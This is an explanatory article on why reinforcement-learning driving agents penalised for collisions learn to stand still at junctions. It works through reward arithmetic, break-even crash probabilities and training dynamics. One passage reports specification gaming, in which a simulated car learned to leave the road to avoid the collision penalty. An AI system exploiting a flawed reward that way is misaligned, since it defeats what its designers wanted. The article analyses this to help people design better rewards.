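# Why driving agents penalised for collisions can learn to stop and never cross, and how to prevent it

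## The crossing task and what it means for stopping to win

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Researchers train driving agents this way, mostly in simulation, where crashes hurt nobody. To encourage safe driving, designers usually give the agent a negative number for every collision. Sometimes the agent then learns to stand still, which keeps it from driving into anything but also from reaching its destination.

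The failure is easiest to follow in a single task, in which a car must cross, or turn through, a junction without traffic lights while vehicles on the other road have priority. *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) gives a version simple enough to work through by hand. The car starts from a standstill, and the attempt ends after 100 steps of 0.2 seconds, or 20 seconds, whether or not the car has crossed. Other vehicles appear at random, with a probability of 0.2 each second in four of the five scenarios. In the hardest, called Challenge, the probability is 0.7 and the car must cross six lanes.

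Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env*, part of an open-source driving simulator, contains a version of the task that anyone can run. Researchers still use it, for example as a test case in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026). The two versions differ in ways that matter for a car that stops.

| | Isele and colleagues | Farama Foundation |
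|---|---|---|
| Actions | accelerate, decelerate, hold speed (or, in a simpler variant, wait and go) | slower, idle, faster |
| Arrival | +1 | +1 |
| Collision | −10 | −5 |
| Other reward | −0.01 per step | up to +1 per step for driving faster than 7 m/s |
| Time limit | 20 s | 13 s |
| Standing still earns | −0.01 per step, −1 over a full episode | 0 per step |

("Idle" here means holding the current speed. It does not mean parking.)

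### Reinforcement learning at the junction

At each step the agent receives an observation. For the agent that accelerates and decelerates, Isele and colleagues used a coarse grid laid over the road, reaching 20 metres ahead and 90 metres to either side. Each square records the heading, speed and time to collision of any vehicle in it. The grid does not include the other drivers' intentions. The agent's policy, here a trained neural network, turns the observation into an action: slow down, hold speed, or speed up. The simulator then moves everything forward one step and returns a reward. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the agent crashes, arrives or reaches the time limit, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. Training changes the policy to raise the average return.

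Most designers discount later rewards. They multiply a reward that lies k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1, so the return becomes

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and four decisions per second on a similar junction. At these settings, a reward of 1 for arriving is worth about 0.82 at the start if the agent arrives after 5 seconds, and about 0.45 if it arrives after 20. Discounting therefore favours an early arrival, but it also shrinks the penalty for a crash far in the future.

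The time limit, or timeout, exists largely because of policies that stop. Hoel and colleagues point out that an episode could go on forever if the policy stops the car. They cut episodes off at 20 seconds and left the last step of each timed-out episode out of the training data, so that the agent would not learn that waiting long enough ends the episode. The Farama Foundation's code similarly marks an episode as "terminated" after a crash or an arrival and as "truncated" when time runs out.

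*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that used the driving simulator CARLA, more than 80% of which relied on model-free methods. A model-free agent has no built-in model of how traffic moves. Unless someone gives it examples, it can learn that crossing brings more reward than waiting only by trying to cross, and its early attempts tend to fail.

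### Waiting for a gap, and never leaving

A careful driver also stops at this junction. What sets the careful driver apart is leaving when a safe gap comes. Degenerate stopping is a learned policy of staying still indefinitely, including when a safe gap is available. (It is also distinct from the freezing robot problem, in which a planner halts because its predictions leave it no path that counts as safe.)

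Applying the definition requires specifying what counts as a safe gap. *Towards Adapting Reinforcement Learning Agents to New Tasks* (2024) counts a crossing as safe only if the gap between two oncoming cars is at least 80 pixels wide. Its simulated car can only stop or go, and the cross traffic has right of way. The observation includes a yes-or-no entry for whether a safe gap exists. Correct waiting in this task means stopping when the entry is "no" and going when it is "yes", while a degenerate policy stops in both cases.

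Sometimes no gap in traffic appears. The documentation page for the runnable junction, Farama Foundation's *Intersection*, warns that the simulated cars occasionally crash into one another and block the road, and it describes waiting out the episode as reasonable for the agent's car when that happens. A single episode that ends with the car stationary is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned never to cross.

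A high share of timeouts also doesn't prove that a policy is degenerate, meaning that it never crosses. Isele and colleagues compared their trained agents with a hand-written rule that lets the car go only when the predicted time to a collision exceeds a threshold, which they set at the lowest value that gave no crashes. In the Challenge scenario, the car crossed in only 39.2% of 10,000 trials under this rule and ran out of time in the other 60.8%. Their best trained agent faced the same kind of traffic and crossed in 98.46% of trials, with collisions in 0.84%. Usable gaps were therefore nearly always available, counting those that other cars opened by braking, and the rule rejected most of them. The rule is overcautious but not degenerate, because the car still goes when a gap is large enough to meet the threshold.

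How long a car should wait can also depend on how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the example of a car in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car up one place and carries no risk. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it up one place and a 10% chance of causing a crash. With unlimited time the car should never overtake, since the queue will get it to the exit eventually. With one step left and one place to go, overtaking becomes worth the risk because it succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 50% for staying in the queue. Waiting at a junction differs from waiting in this queue because it brings the car no closer to the other side.

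### Two senses of "dominant"

Engineers sometimes call stopping the dominant strategy for an agent that is penalised for collisions. The strict and loose senses of "dominant" lead to different conclusions.

In the strict sense, stopping is dominant if it earns at least as much as any alternative whatever the traffic does. That holds for the simplest safety reward in use, which Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a negative number on collision and zero otherwise. If nothing else enters the reward, no policy can earn more than zero, and a parked car that nobody hits earns zero. A perfect driver would also earn zero, so the agent has no incentive to drive, and even a slight risk of crashing makes stopping the better choice.

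An arrival bonus normally means that stopping is no longer strictly dominant, because crossing earns more in some traffic conditions, such as an empty road. Stopping can still be dominant in the loose sense that it has a higher expected return than any crossing policy the agent can currently carry out. The Challenge scenario, for example, has a reward of +1, −10 and −0.01 per step. Without discounting, standing still for all 100 steps earns −1. An agent early in training that crashes in half its attempts, at about 40 steps each, earns roughly −5 on average. The trained agent, at its published success rate and crossing time, earns about +0.5. Under the same reward, stopping is therefore much better than crossing for the early agent but worse for the trained one. The break-even collision probability, the chance of a crash per attempt at which crossing and stopping have equal expected return,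 lies between the two agents' crash rates.

Whether stopping wins in the strict sense depends only on the reward and the task, so a designer can check it before training. Whether it wins in the loose sense also depends on how well the agent currently drives. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) similarly argues that whether a collision penalty discourages crashes without discouraging driving altogether depends on the current policy's performance. People need the loose sense for most rewards that include something for arriving.

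### Two causes that look alike

A car that will not leave the line may be there for either of two reasons.

One reason an agent may learn to stop is that stopping is the best policy under the reward. Strict dominance guarantees this but isn't necessary. Stopping is also the best policy if the traffic is so dense, or the penalty so large relative to the arrival bonus, that even the best possible driver would lose on average by attempting to cross. In either case, more training will only reinforce stopping.

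The clearest cases come from agents trained with a collision-only reward. *VLM-RL* (2024) and its successor, *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), both trained such agents as baselines, over whole routes through a simulated town. In *VLM-RL*, two of them covered 4.7 and 14.8 metres on average in testing and completed no routes. In *DriveVLM-RL*, the same group retrained the baseline among pedestrians and bicycles as well as cars, and the agent averaged about 14 metres per episode during training. Its collision rate was 0.083, while the group's new method had a rate of 0.190 but drove 1,347 metres per episode. Ranking the two by collision rate alone would therefore favour the agent that barely moved. Both results come from one group, and the baseline figures in *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) are identical to the 2024 ones, so they add no independent run. However, the outcome can also be predicted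 from the arithmetic of the reward.

The other reason is that crossing is the best policy but training never reaches it. The agent crashes repeatedly at the start, finds that slowing down loses less reward, and learns to stand still before it can cross well enough for crossing to earn more than stopping. After that it rarely attempts to cross, so it gets little practice. Knox and colleagues describe the danger as getting stuck in a "conservative local optimum of not moving". A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy would do better. *State Dropout-Based Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving at Unsignalized Intersections* (2022) reports a related difficulty at junctions without signals, where an agent penalised for both collisions and timeouts keeps exploiting a suboptimal policy once it has adopted one.

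People confuse a reward that favours stopping with a failure to learn to cross, even in published papers. *VLM-RL* describes the stationary car under the collision-only reward as a local optimum and attributes it partly to the difficulty of exploration. But no policy can earn more than zero under that reward, so exploration cannot find a better one. When the reward favours stopping, the designer has to change it, because better training won't solve the problem. If the reward favours crossing but the agent still stops, the designer can keep the reward as a statement of the task and change how the agent learns.

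A rough check is to compare the return of any policy known to cross, even a clumsy one, with the return from standing still. In the Challenge scenario, the overcautious rule earns about −0.5 on the same undiscounted basis, even with all its timeouts, while standing still earns −1. If an agent learned to stand still there, the fault would lie in the training, because a better policy was available.

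Driving agents penalised for collisions can still learn to reach their goals. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained agents on recorded traffic scenes with a reward of +1 for reaching a goal and −0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. In unseen scenes, the agents reached 99.8% of their goals, and 0.14% of agents neither arrived, crashed nor left the road.

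### Whose error it is

When the reward favours stopping, an agent that stops has found the policy with the highest return. The objective is misspecified because the return does not measure what the designer wanted. Most people would rank a successful trip above leaving the car parked, and leaving it parked above a trip certain to end in a crash. Knox and colleagues use this ordering to test reward functions. A collision-only reward ranks the parked car above the crash but does not distinguish it from the successful trip. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that risk rises as soon as a vehicle starts moving, so the reward has to provide some incentive to move. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019), which concerns a self-steering vessel, adds a small constant penalty per step because a vessel standing still in a safe place would otherwise earn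 zero.

Stopping is one of several driving examples of reward hacking, also called specification gaming, in which an agent obtains a high return through behaviour its designer did not want. In the trials for *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), a simulated car was penalised less for leaving the road than for a collision, and it learned to drive off the road instead of avoiding other vehicles.

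Knox and colleagues object to both names because they "implicitly and unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed utility function". The objection is sound, and it matters in practice because "hacking" suggests that the agent needs restraining, when the fix is to correct a line in the reward function. The name fits even less well when the reward favours crossing but training stalls before the agent learns to cross, because that agent is collecting less reward than it could and has exploited nothing.

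## Calculating whether the reward prefers stopping

Finding the break-even collision probability takes one line of algebra and three numbers. Let G be the reward for arriving and C the size of the collision penalty, written as a positive number, so that a crash earns −C. Let S be the return for standing still until time runs out. If an attempt to cross ends in a crash with probability p and in an arrival otherwise, its expected return is

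(1 − p)G − pC

Crossing pays when this is greater than S, which rearranges to

p < (G − S) / (G + C)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. An agent that crashes more often than this per attempt earns more by staying where it is.

### Working the formula

With G = 1 and S = 0, a collision penalty of 10 puts the break-even collision probability at 1/11, or 9.1%, so the agent needs more than ten arrivals per crash for crossing to be better than stopping. A penalty of 100 lowers it to 1/101, or 1.0%. Multiplying every reward and penalty by 50 doesn't change the break-even probability, because it depends only on their ratios.

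A penalty for running out of time makes standing still less attractive. With a timeout penalty of 1, S = −1, and for C = 10 the break-even point rises from 9.1% to 2/11, or 18.2%. For C = 100 it also doubles, but only from 1.0% to 2.0%. Raising it to 18.2% would take a timeout penalty of about 17.

The formula can also be used to detect two kinds of broken reward. If S is at least as large as G, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and standing still scores at least as well as perfect driving. If a timeout is penalised more than a collision, the right-hand side exceeds 100%, and the agent scores better by driving into a certain collision than by waiting.

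S can be larger than it looks. Delavari and colleagues list a small bonus for every step without a collision among the rewards used in the CARLA simulator. A parked car collects this bonus too, and usually for longer than a car that crosses. Suppose the bonus is 0.01 per step, the episode lasts up to 100 steps, a successful car arrives at step 40 and a crash happens at step 20. With G = 1 and C = 10, standing still earns 1, arriving earns 1.4 and crashing earns −9.8. The break-even crash probability falls from 9.1% to 3.6%. At a bonus of 0.017 per step, standing still earns slightly more than arriving.

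The problem arises because the episode ends on arrival, which stops the bonus. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) used a similar survival bonus in a simulator whose episodes always run for 15 seconds, so a car that had already arrived kept receiving it.

The probability p is the chance of a crash over a whole episode. If a trip includes ten junctions and only the final arrival is rewarded, a break-even of 9.1% for the trip allows a crash chance of just 0.95% at each junction. If the agent also receives reward along the way, G for the first junction must include all the reward it can expect after that junction.

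### What discounting changes

Most training algorithms discount, so the agent compares shrunken versions of G and C. If an arrival comes at step a and a crash at step c, break-even becomes

(γᵃG − S) / (γᵃG + γᶜC)

where S is now the discounted return for standing still. When S = 0 and crash and arrival are equally distant, the two discounts cancel and nothing changes. They rarely are equally distant, since a crash happens partway. Take G = 1, C = 10 and γ = 0.99, with a crash at step 30 and an arrival at step 100. The arrival is worth 0.37 at the start and the crash −7.4, so break-even drops from 9.1% to about 4.7%.

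The effect is milder at a single junction. With the crash at step 20 and the arrival at step 40, break-even is 7.6%. The effect is stronger on long routes and in simulations with short time steps. Halving the time step doubles the number of steps to the arrival, so leaving γ at 0.99 unintentionally makes the agent more short-sighted.

Discounting also weakens a timeout penalty, because a timeout comes later than a crash or an arrival. In the example with a timeout penalty of 1, if the crash and the arrival both come at step 40 and the timeout at step 100, the timeout penalty is worth only 0.37 at the start, and break-even falls from 18.2% to 14.1%.

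Knox and colleagues leave out discounting when they judge a reward, because they consider it part of the solution method rather than the problem when a task has a definite end. The calculation is worth doing both ways, since the undiscounted figure describes the task and the discounted figure describes what the algorithm maximises. In the example with the distant arrival, the break-even crash rate is 9.1% without discounting and 4.7% with it. An agent that crashes in 7% of attempts should therefore cross to do best at the task, but stay put to do best on its training objective.

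### Waiting for a better gap

The calculation so far compares leaving now with never leaving. An agent at a junction can also skip this gap and take a later one, which changes what the break-even figure means.

Suppose G = 1, C = 10 and S = 0, and the gap now in front of the car carries an 8% chance of a crash. That is below the break-even risk of 9.1%, so crossing beats never crossing, with an expected return of 0.12. But suppose a gap with only a 2% crash risk also has an even chance of appearing before time runs out. Taking that gap would have an expected return of 0.78, so the agent should wait for it, because waiting is worth at least 0.39.

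In general, the agent should take a gap only if its crash probability is below (G − W)/(G + C), where W is the value of waiting and then acting as well as possible. The agent can always wait forever, so W is never less than S, and this threshold is never higher than the break-even figure. Here it is 5.5%.

Permanent stopping is therefore optimal only if no gap the agent can reach has a crash probability below break-even. This is a much stricter condition than a high average crash probability. If one gap in four carries a 1% crash risk and the other three carry 40% each, an agent that cannot tell them apart crashes in about 30% of its attempts and loses an average of 2.3 per attempt, so it does better to stand still. An agent that crosses only in the good gaps earns an average of 0.89 per attempt under the same reward, so the reward favours crossing.

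### The intersection rewards of Isele and colleagues

The 2017 reward from Isele and colleagues matches the example with the timeout penalty. Standing still for a full episode gives a return of −1, so the break-even crash probability is 18.2%. A more careful calculation also includes the time penalty for the crossing car. Knox and colleagues did this for a turn that takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, assuming that any crash happens halfway through. The return is then 0.8 for arriving, −10.1 for crashing and −1 for standing still. They report a break-even success probability of 0.835, which is equivalent to a crash probability of 16.5%.

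In the Challenge scenario, the best agent took about 40 steps to cross successfully, so arriving earns 0.6 and the break-even crash rate is a little under 15%. That agent's crash rate was 0.84%, far below break-even, and this reward would not push a competent driver towards stopping.

The published results can also be used to compare three fixed policies under harsher collision penalties: the best trained agent, the overcautious hand-written rule, and standing still. At a penalty of 10, the trained agent earns the most. Above about 125, the cautious rule earns more than the trained agent, and above about 190, standing still does too. The cautious rule still earns more than standing still, because it sometimes arrives and did not crash in 10,000 trials. At a penalty of 1,000, the reward therefore favours waiting for a large gap, but a designer who compared only the trained agent with a parked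 car would wrongly conclude that it favours stopping. These comparisons do not predict the results of training, because a retrained agent would presumably drive more carefully under the harsher penalty.

However, zero crashes in 10,000 trials is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At a penalty of 1,000, the rule beats standing still if its crash rate is below about 5 in 10,000. At a penalty of 100,000, the rate must be below about 5 in a million, and 10,000 trials are too few to show whether it is.

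The same paper includes harder trials, in which parked obstacles hid part of the road, the other cars did not brake, and the time limit was 60 seconds. If the reward was unchanged, standing still in these trials gave a return of −3. With the shortest obstacles, the agent that could only wait or go crashed in 29.2% of trials and arrived in 70.7%, for an undiscounted return of about −2.7, barely better than standing still. With longer obstacles, it crashed in 36.7% and 27.9% of trials and often ran out of time, for returns of about −4.2 and −4.6, which are worse than standing still. There, training had produced an agent that went when the reward favoured staying, the opposite of degenerate stopping. Adding a third action, creeping forward to see past the obstacle, cut crashes to between 3.7% and 7.1%, well below the break-even rate. Whether stopping is optimal can therefore depend on which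 actions the designer makes available, even if the reward stays the same.

A later reward from the same group has no collision penalty. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, used predictions of the other cars' movements to block unsafe actions, and recorded no collisions during training. For one agent, the reward for a successful crossing was 0.1(d − 10), where d is the smallest distance in metres to another vehicle during the trial, capped at 50. The reward for a timeout was −1, −5 or −10 in different runs. They started the 20-second clock only when a safe action first became possible, so every trial offered at least one chance to cross.

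The value of waiting can lead an agent to time out even though a timeout never earns more than a successful crossing. Even a crossing that left no distance at all would earn −1, the same as the mildest timeout penalty, yet timeouts became more common as training went on, and their number depended on the size of the penalty. Suppose an agent could cross now with 10 metres to spare and earn 0, or wait for a chance to cross with 50 metres to spare and earn 4. With a timeout penalty of 1, waiting has the higher expected reward if the chance of getting the wider gap is above 20%. That threshold rises to 56% with a penalty of 5 and 71% with a penalty of 10. Some of the timeouts under the mild penalty may therefore be good gambles that failed. A larger penalty makes such gambles less attractive, but it also produces larger and less stable updates during training, and the paper warns that this limits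 how high the penalty can go.

### A reward with nothing for arriving

In the pure case G is zero, and the formula gives a break-even of zero whenever standing still is free.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a reward of this kind in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. The group, mostly from Waymo, had more than 100,000 miles of recorded human driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. Their reward has two terms. The first is negative when the car comes within a metre of another object, and becomes more negative as the car gets closer. The second is negative when the car comes within a metre of the road's edge or leaves the road. Both are otherwise zero, so the return is never positive, and neither term measures progress.

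They compared four ways of training. Two used only imitation, in which a network learns to copy the human drivers. One used only reinforcement learning on this reward. The fourth, their own method, combined imitation with reinforcement learning. The table gives results for agents trained on the hardest tenth of the data. A failure is a segment with at least one collision or departure from the road, and progress is the distance the agent covered relative to the human driver.

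| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, from recordings alone | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation, practising in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Both combined | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The paper's main finding was that the combined method was the safest in the hard scenes, but the progress column is more relevant to the question of stopping. Agents guided only by the penalty still drove, covering 71% to 78% of the human distance, depending on the training data. With the training data used for the table, they also failed more often across all scenes than agents trained in the other three ways.

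In an appendix, Jaeger and colleagues argue that always standing still would be optimal for this reward in reactive traffic, where the other simulated vehicles respond to the agent, for example by braking for it. They give two reasons why the agent drove anyway. First, it also learned from human driving, which encouraged it to move. Second, the other vehicles were on log replay, meaning they repeated their recorded movements whatever the agent did, so a car that stopped where the human driver kept going was liable to be hit from behind.

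The second reason fits into the formula. If a stationary car gets hit with probability q, standing still earns S = −qC, and break-even becomes

(G + qC) / (G + C)

With G = 0, the break-even crash probability is q, so driving scores higher whenever it is less likely to end in a crash than parking in the path of traffic that will not brake. With G = 1, C = 10 and a 20% chance of being hit while stopped, break-even is 27%, three times its value in traffic that always avoids the car. A reward that favours stopping on a real road can therefore seem to work in log replay, and the fault appears only in traffic that brakes.

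Two details in Lu and colleagues' results support this account. One of their illustrations shows the agent trained only by reinforcement learning slowing down in an intersection and being hit from behind. They also sorted a sample of failures by type, and 15 of the 40 from the combined method were collisions in which a replayed vehicle hit the agent after the agent had left the recorded path.

Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because the agent trained by reinforcement learning alone had no human driving to copy and still covered most of the distance. Log replay must explain more of that agent's result. Two other features probably helped. A perfectly safe drive earns zero reward, the same as staying safely parked, so the agent has no incentive to stop while the road around it is clear. Lu and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.92, under which a penalty 50 steps ahead counts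 for about 1.5% of its size, so the agent has little reason to avoid a junction it has not yet reached.

Jaeger and colleagues argued for their conclusion but did not test it by retraining the agent in reactive traffic. Their argument is short and hard to fault, though, and the collision-only agents in VLM-RL behaved as it implies, covering a few metres and completing no routes. Lu and colleagues themselves found that adding a small reward for progress led to much more progress without a major loss of safety.

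### What published rewards asked for

Knox and colleagues surveyed published rewards in 2021 and found that most favoured driving over stopping, which suggests that designers do not commonly set collision penalties too high.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 of them closely, asking their authors for details the papers left out. For each reward, it calculated the return of three imaginary trips: one where the car drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination, one where it stays parked, and one where it arrives. A sound reward gives the highest return to arriving, followed by staying parked and then crashing. One of the 10 tasks made collisions impossible, which left nine rewards to test.

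Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. The table below shows some of the returns and the break-even probability that follows from them. The first row is the reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017. CIRL is a 2018 method for driving from camera images, and LeTS-Drive is a 2019 system for driving through crowds.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive | Break-even crash probability |
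|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none: a certain crash beats parking |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | none: a certain crash beats parking |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 16.5% |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 3.8% |

(For LeTS-Drive the appendix prints a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The −2,342 here includes it, and agrees with the indifference point the authors report.)

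The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 for complete collision damage, so an agent that drives half a kilometre and then wrecks the car still scores almost 500 points. Several of the other rewards failed similarly because they gave points for speed or distance at every step, and the total far exceeded the penalty.

The two rewards that ranked the trips correctly still favoured driving for agents that crashed often. Knox and colleagues converted each break-even point into kilometres driven per collision and compared it with estimates for American drivers. LeTS-Drive, the stricter of the two, broke even at about one collision per kilometre. Its reward would still favour driving for an agent that crashed about 2,000 times as often as drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, the most dangerous human group they considered. To bring the break-even point to that group's crash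 rate, the collision penalty would have to rise from about 2,300 to roughly 4.5 million, with everything else unchanged.

The comparison is rough, as its authors acknowledge. They had to assume a path length for several tasks, and the human figures count only collisions reported to the police. Converting to kilometres also exaggerates the risk of short tasks. The junction in Isele and colleagues' work is 20 metres of especially dangerous driving, and most of a typical kilometre is safer. One of the seven rewards that favoured the crash came from a racing video game, where ordinary safety standards don't apply. These caveats don't make the rewards acceptable, because one crash in every six junctions is intolerable under any conversion.

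Later papers do not clearly set a lower break-even collision probability. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) used +1 for reaching the goal and tried collision penalties from 1 to 5, which puts break-even between 50% and 17% if standing still earns 0. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), also on intersections, gives +100 for arriving and −50 for a collision, so break-even is 67% on those two terms alone. It adds rewards at every step, including up to 2 for staying close to a reference path. If that term depends only on position, a car parked on the path for 50 steps could receive as much as it would for arriving, so the full reward might favour stopping. A designer therefore has to include every reward term when calculating break-even.

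*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) uses one policy to drive many vehicles at once and gives each vehicle a reward of 0.25 for every waypoint it reaches. The collision penalty is C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. For a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second with the highest possible C, the penalty is 2. The break-even crash probability is then 11% if one waypoint lies ahead and 56% if ten do. Lower values of C produce more reckless drivers, which is intentional because the simulation is meant to contain varied traffic.

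So the published record does not suggest that researchers habitually write rewards under which a good driver should stay parked. They may have begun with stricter penalties, seen that the car stayed still, and lowered them. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward said they had adjusted it by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues also suspect that low collision penalties partly served to get around the difficulty of exploration. If researchers did lower their penalties for these reasons, the rewards that produced parked cars went unpublished.

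### A penalty strict enough for the road

Suppose a designer wants to set the reward for a risk tolerance closer to a human driver's, say one crash in 100,000 trips. With S = 0, the formula requires C to be about 100,000 times G. An agent that crashes on half its trips then has an expected loss of about 50,000 G per trip if it drives. An agent that crashes once in 1,000 trips, which would be a respectable result for a research agent, still has an expected loss of about 99 G. Given their crash rates, both agents are right to stay parked. Every agent drives badly at the start of training, so a penalty strict enough for acceptable driving makes staying parked the better choice at that stage.

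Reducing the collision penalty brings back the risk of reckless driving. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) consider a car learning to overtake, with returns between −1 and 1 for any trip without an accident. If the penalty multiplied by the accident probability is negligible compared with those returns, the agent may do better by driving recklessly and completing more manoeuvres. They conclude that the penalty must be much larger than 1/p to keep the accident probability at p. For a probability of one in a billion, the penalty must be much larger than a billion.

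They also show why such a penalty makes learning hard even for an agent that keeps driving. The variance of the return grows roughly as pC². With one crash in 100,000 trips and C = 100,000 G, the standard deviation of a single trip's return is about 316 G, while the quantity the agent is trying to improve is around 1 G. Estimating the average return to within 0.1 G takes about 10 million trips. The agent also completes 100,000 trips on average before its first crash, and until then nothing in its experience shows that its driving is too risky. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that safety needs hard limits outside the learned part of the system.

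Knox and colleagues anticipate the objection that a realistic collision penalty would trap the agent in a policy of not moving, but they reject the usual response of lowering the penalty. The reward defines the task, so how badly a crash counts should not depend on how well the current agent drives, just as a driving test should not become easier because the candidate is a beginner. A penalty lowered to suit a weak agent would also be too small once the agent improved. They would keep the realistic penalty and help the agent learn by starting it with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or by using temporary shaping, such as a collision penalty that starts small and rises to its true value.

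Their reply is right about what the reward is for. A team that lowers the penalty until the car moves can no longer use the return to decide whether the car is fit to drive, because an agent that crashes in one attempt out of six now gets a higher return than one that stays stopped. Nothing is lost by keeping the strict penalty for evaluation, even if training uses a gentler one. Whether an agent can learn under the strict penalty, given enough help, is a separate empirical question, which Knox and colleagues did not test and leave to future work.

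## How training settles on stopping when crossing would pay more

Training updates an agent based on its current returns, not the returns it would get after more practice. While the agent's crash rate is above the break-even collision probability, each update makes it less likely to move. It learns to cross only if its crash rate falls below break-even before it stops trying.

### A model with one decision

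Take an agent that makes a single decision per episode. It goes with probability q, and otherwise stays for the whole episode and earns 0. An attempt ends in a crash with probability p, so the expected return is

J = q[(1 − p)G − pC]

A neural network does not store q directly. It outputs a number θ, which can take any value, and the formula q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) turns θ into a probability. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, adjust θ in proportion to the slope of J:

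dJ/dθ = q(1 − q)[(1 − p)G − pC]

The bracket is the expected return of one attempt. Training makes the agent more likely to go if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. For a beginner with p = 0.6 and G = 1, the bracket is −5.6 if C = 10 and +0.1 if C = 0.5. The larger penalty therefore pushes the beginner towards staying and the smaller one towards going, although a driver who crashed in only 1% of attempts should go in both cases.

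The factor q(1 − q) sets the speed of learning. It is 0.25 when the agent goes half the time and about 0.01 when it goes 1% of the time. Even if a stopped agent suddenly became a perfect driver, it would at first be about 25 times slower to learn to go than an agent that still went half the time.

### Practice against giving up

Now suppose practice halves the crash probability every 100 attempts. With C = 10, the probability falls from 60% to the break-even level of 9.1% after 272 attempts. Until then, each attempt loses reward on average, and the expected losses total about 536.

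Whether the agent gets that far depends on how quickly it stops trying to cross. That speed depends on the learning rate, the number by which the algorithm multiplies the slope at each update. The table shows the average effect of one update per episode on an agent that starts by going half the time.

| Learning rate | Lowest chance of going | Episodes needed for 272 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 14% (1 in 7) | about 1,400 |
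| 0.01 | 1.2% (1 in 80) | about 10,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.006% (1 in 16,500) | about 1.5 million |

The agent never gets permanently stuck in this model, because q never reaches zero. But if training ends after 100,000 episodes, the agent with the highest learning rate will still be stopping. Its average return will have climbed from −2.8 to almost 0 and then levelled off, which looks like successful training.

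A smaller penalty helps because it reduces the loss from each crash and the agent reaches break-even sooner. With C = 2, the agent reaches break-even after 85 attempts, and its losses add up to only 31. At a learning rate of 0.01, its chance of going dips to 46% and then recovers.

The halving rule is an assumption, and real algorithms limit updates in ways the model does not. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the policy-gradient method behind most of the agents discussed below, discourages any single update from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%. This slows a collapse but does not reverse it. After twenty cuts of 20%, a 50% chance of going has still fallen to 0.6%.

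Agents sometimes become less cautious as training continues. In an example run on a simulated highway in *BXRL* (2026), a PPO agent first learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the rightmost lane. Its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37 over the first million time steps and reached 0.85 by four million. It then learned to speed up, which made it crash more often, but the reward for speed outweighed the penalties. This agent kept practising while it was cautious because a slow car on a highway is still driving among other cars, whereas a car stopped at a junction gets no practice at crossing.

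### How learning to wait can undo learning to go

At a junction, the agent has to learn to wait when there is no gap in traffic and to go when there is one. One network handles both situations, so a change that improves its behaviour in one can worsen it in the other.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out the mathematics for a small problem of the same shape, with two situations, two actions and one correct action in each. In junction terms, let g be the probability of going when there is a gap and w the probability of waiting when there is none. If the two situations share one adjustable number in the network, g changes at a rate proportional to

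2g²(1 − g)² − g(1 − g)w(1 − w)

The term after the minus sign is the interference. With g = 0.1 and w = 0.5 the rate is negative, so the agent becomes less likely to take a safe gap, even though taking one earns a reward every time. The interference fades once the agent has learned to wait, but by then g may be tiny. At g = 0.01, g grows over 600 times more slowly than at g = 0.5. Schaul and colleagues call this period of slow growth a plateau.

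Their problem has no penalties. A collision penalty would presumably make the agent more likely to wait, because going without a gap would then bring a penalty as well as a missed reward. The plateaus disappeared when the training data came from uniformly random actions instead of the agent's own choices, which suggests that they arise because what an agent does affects what it can learn.

### Pessimistic value estimates

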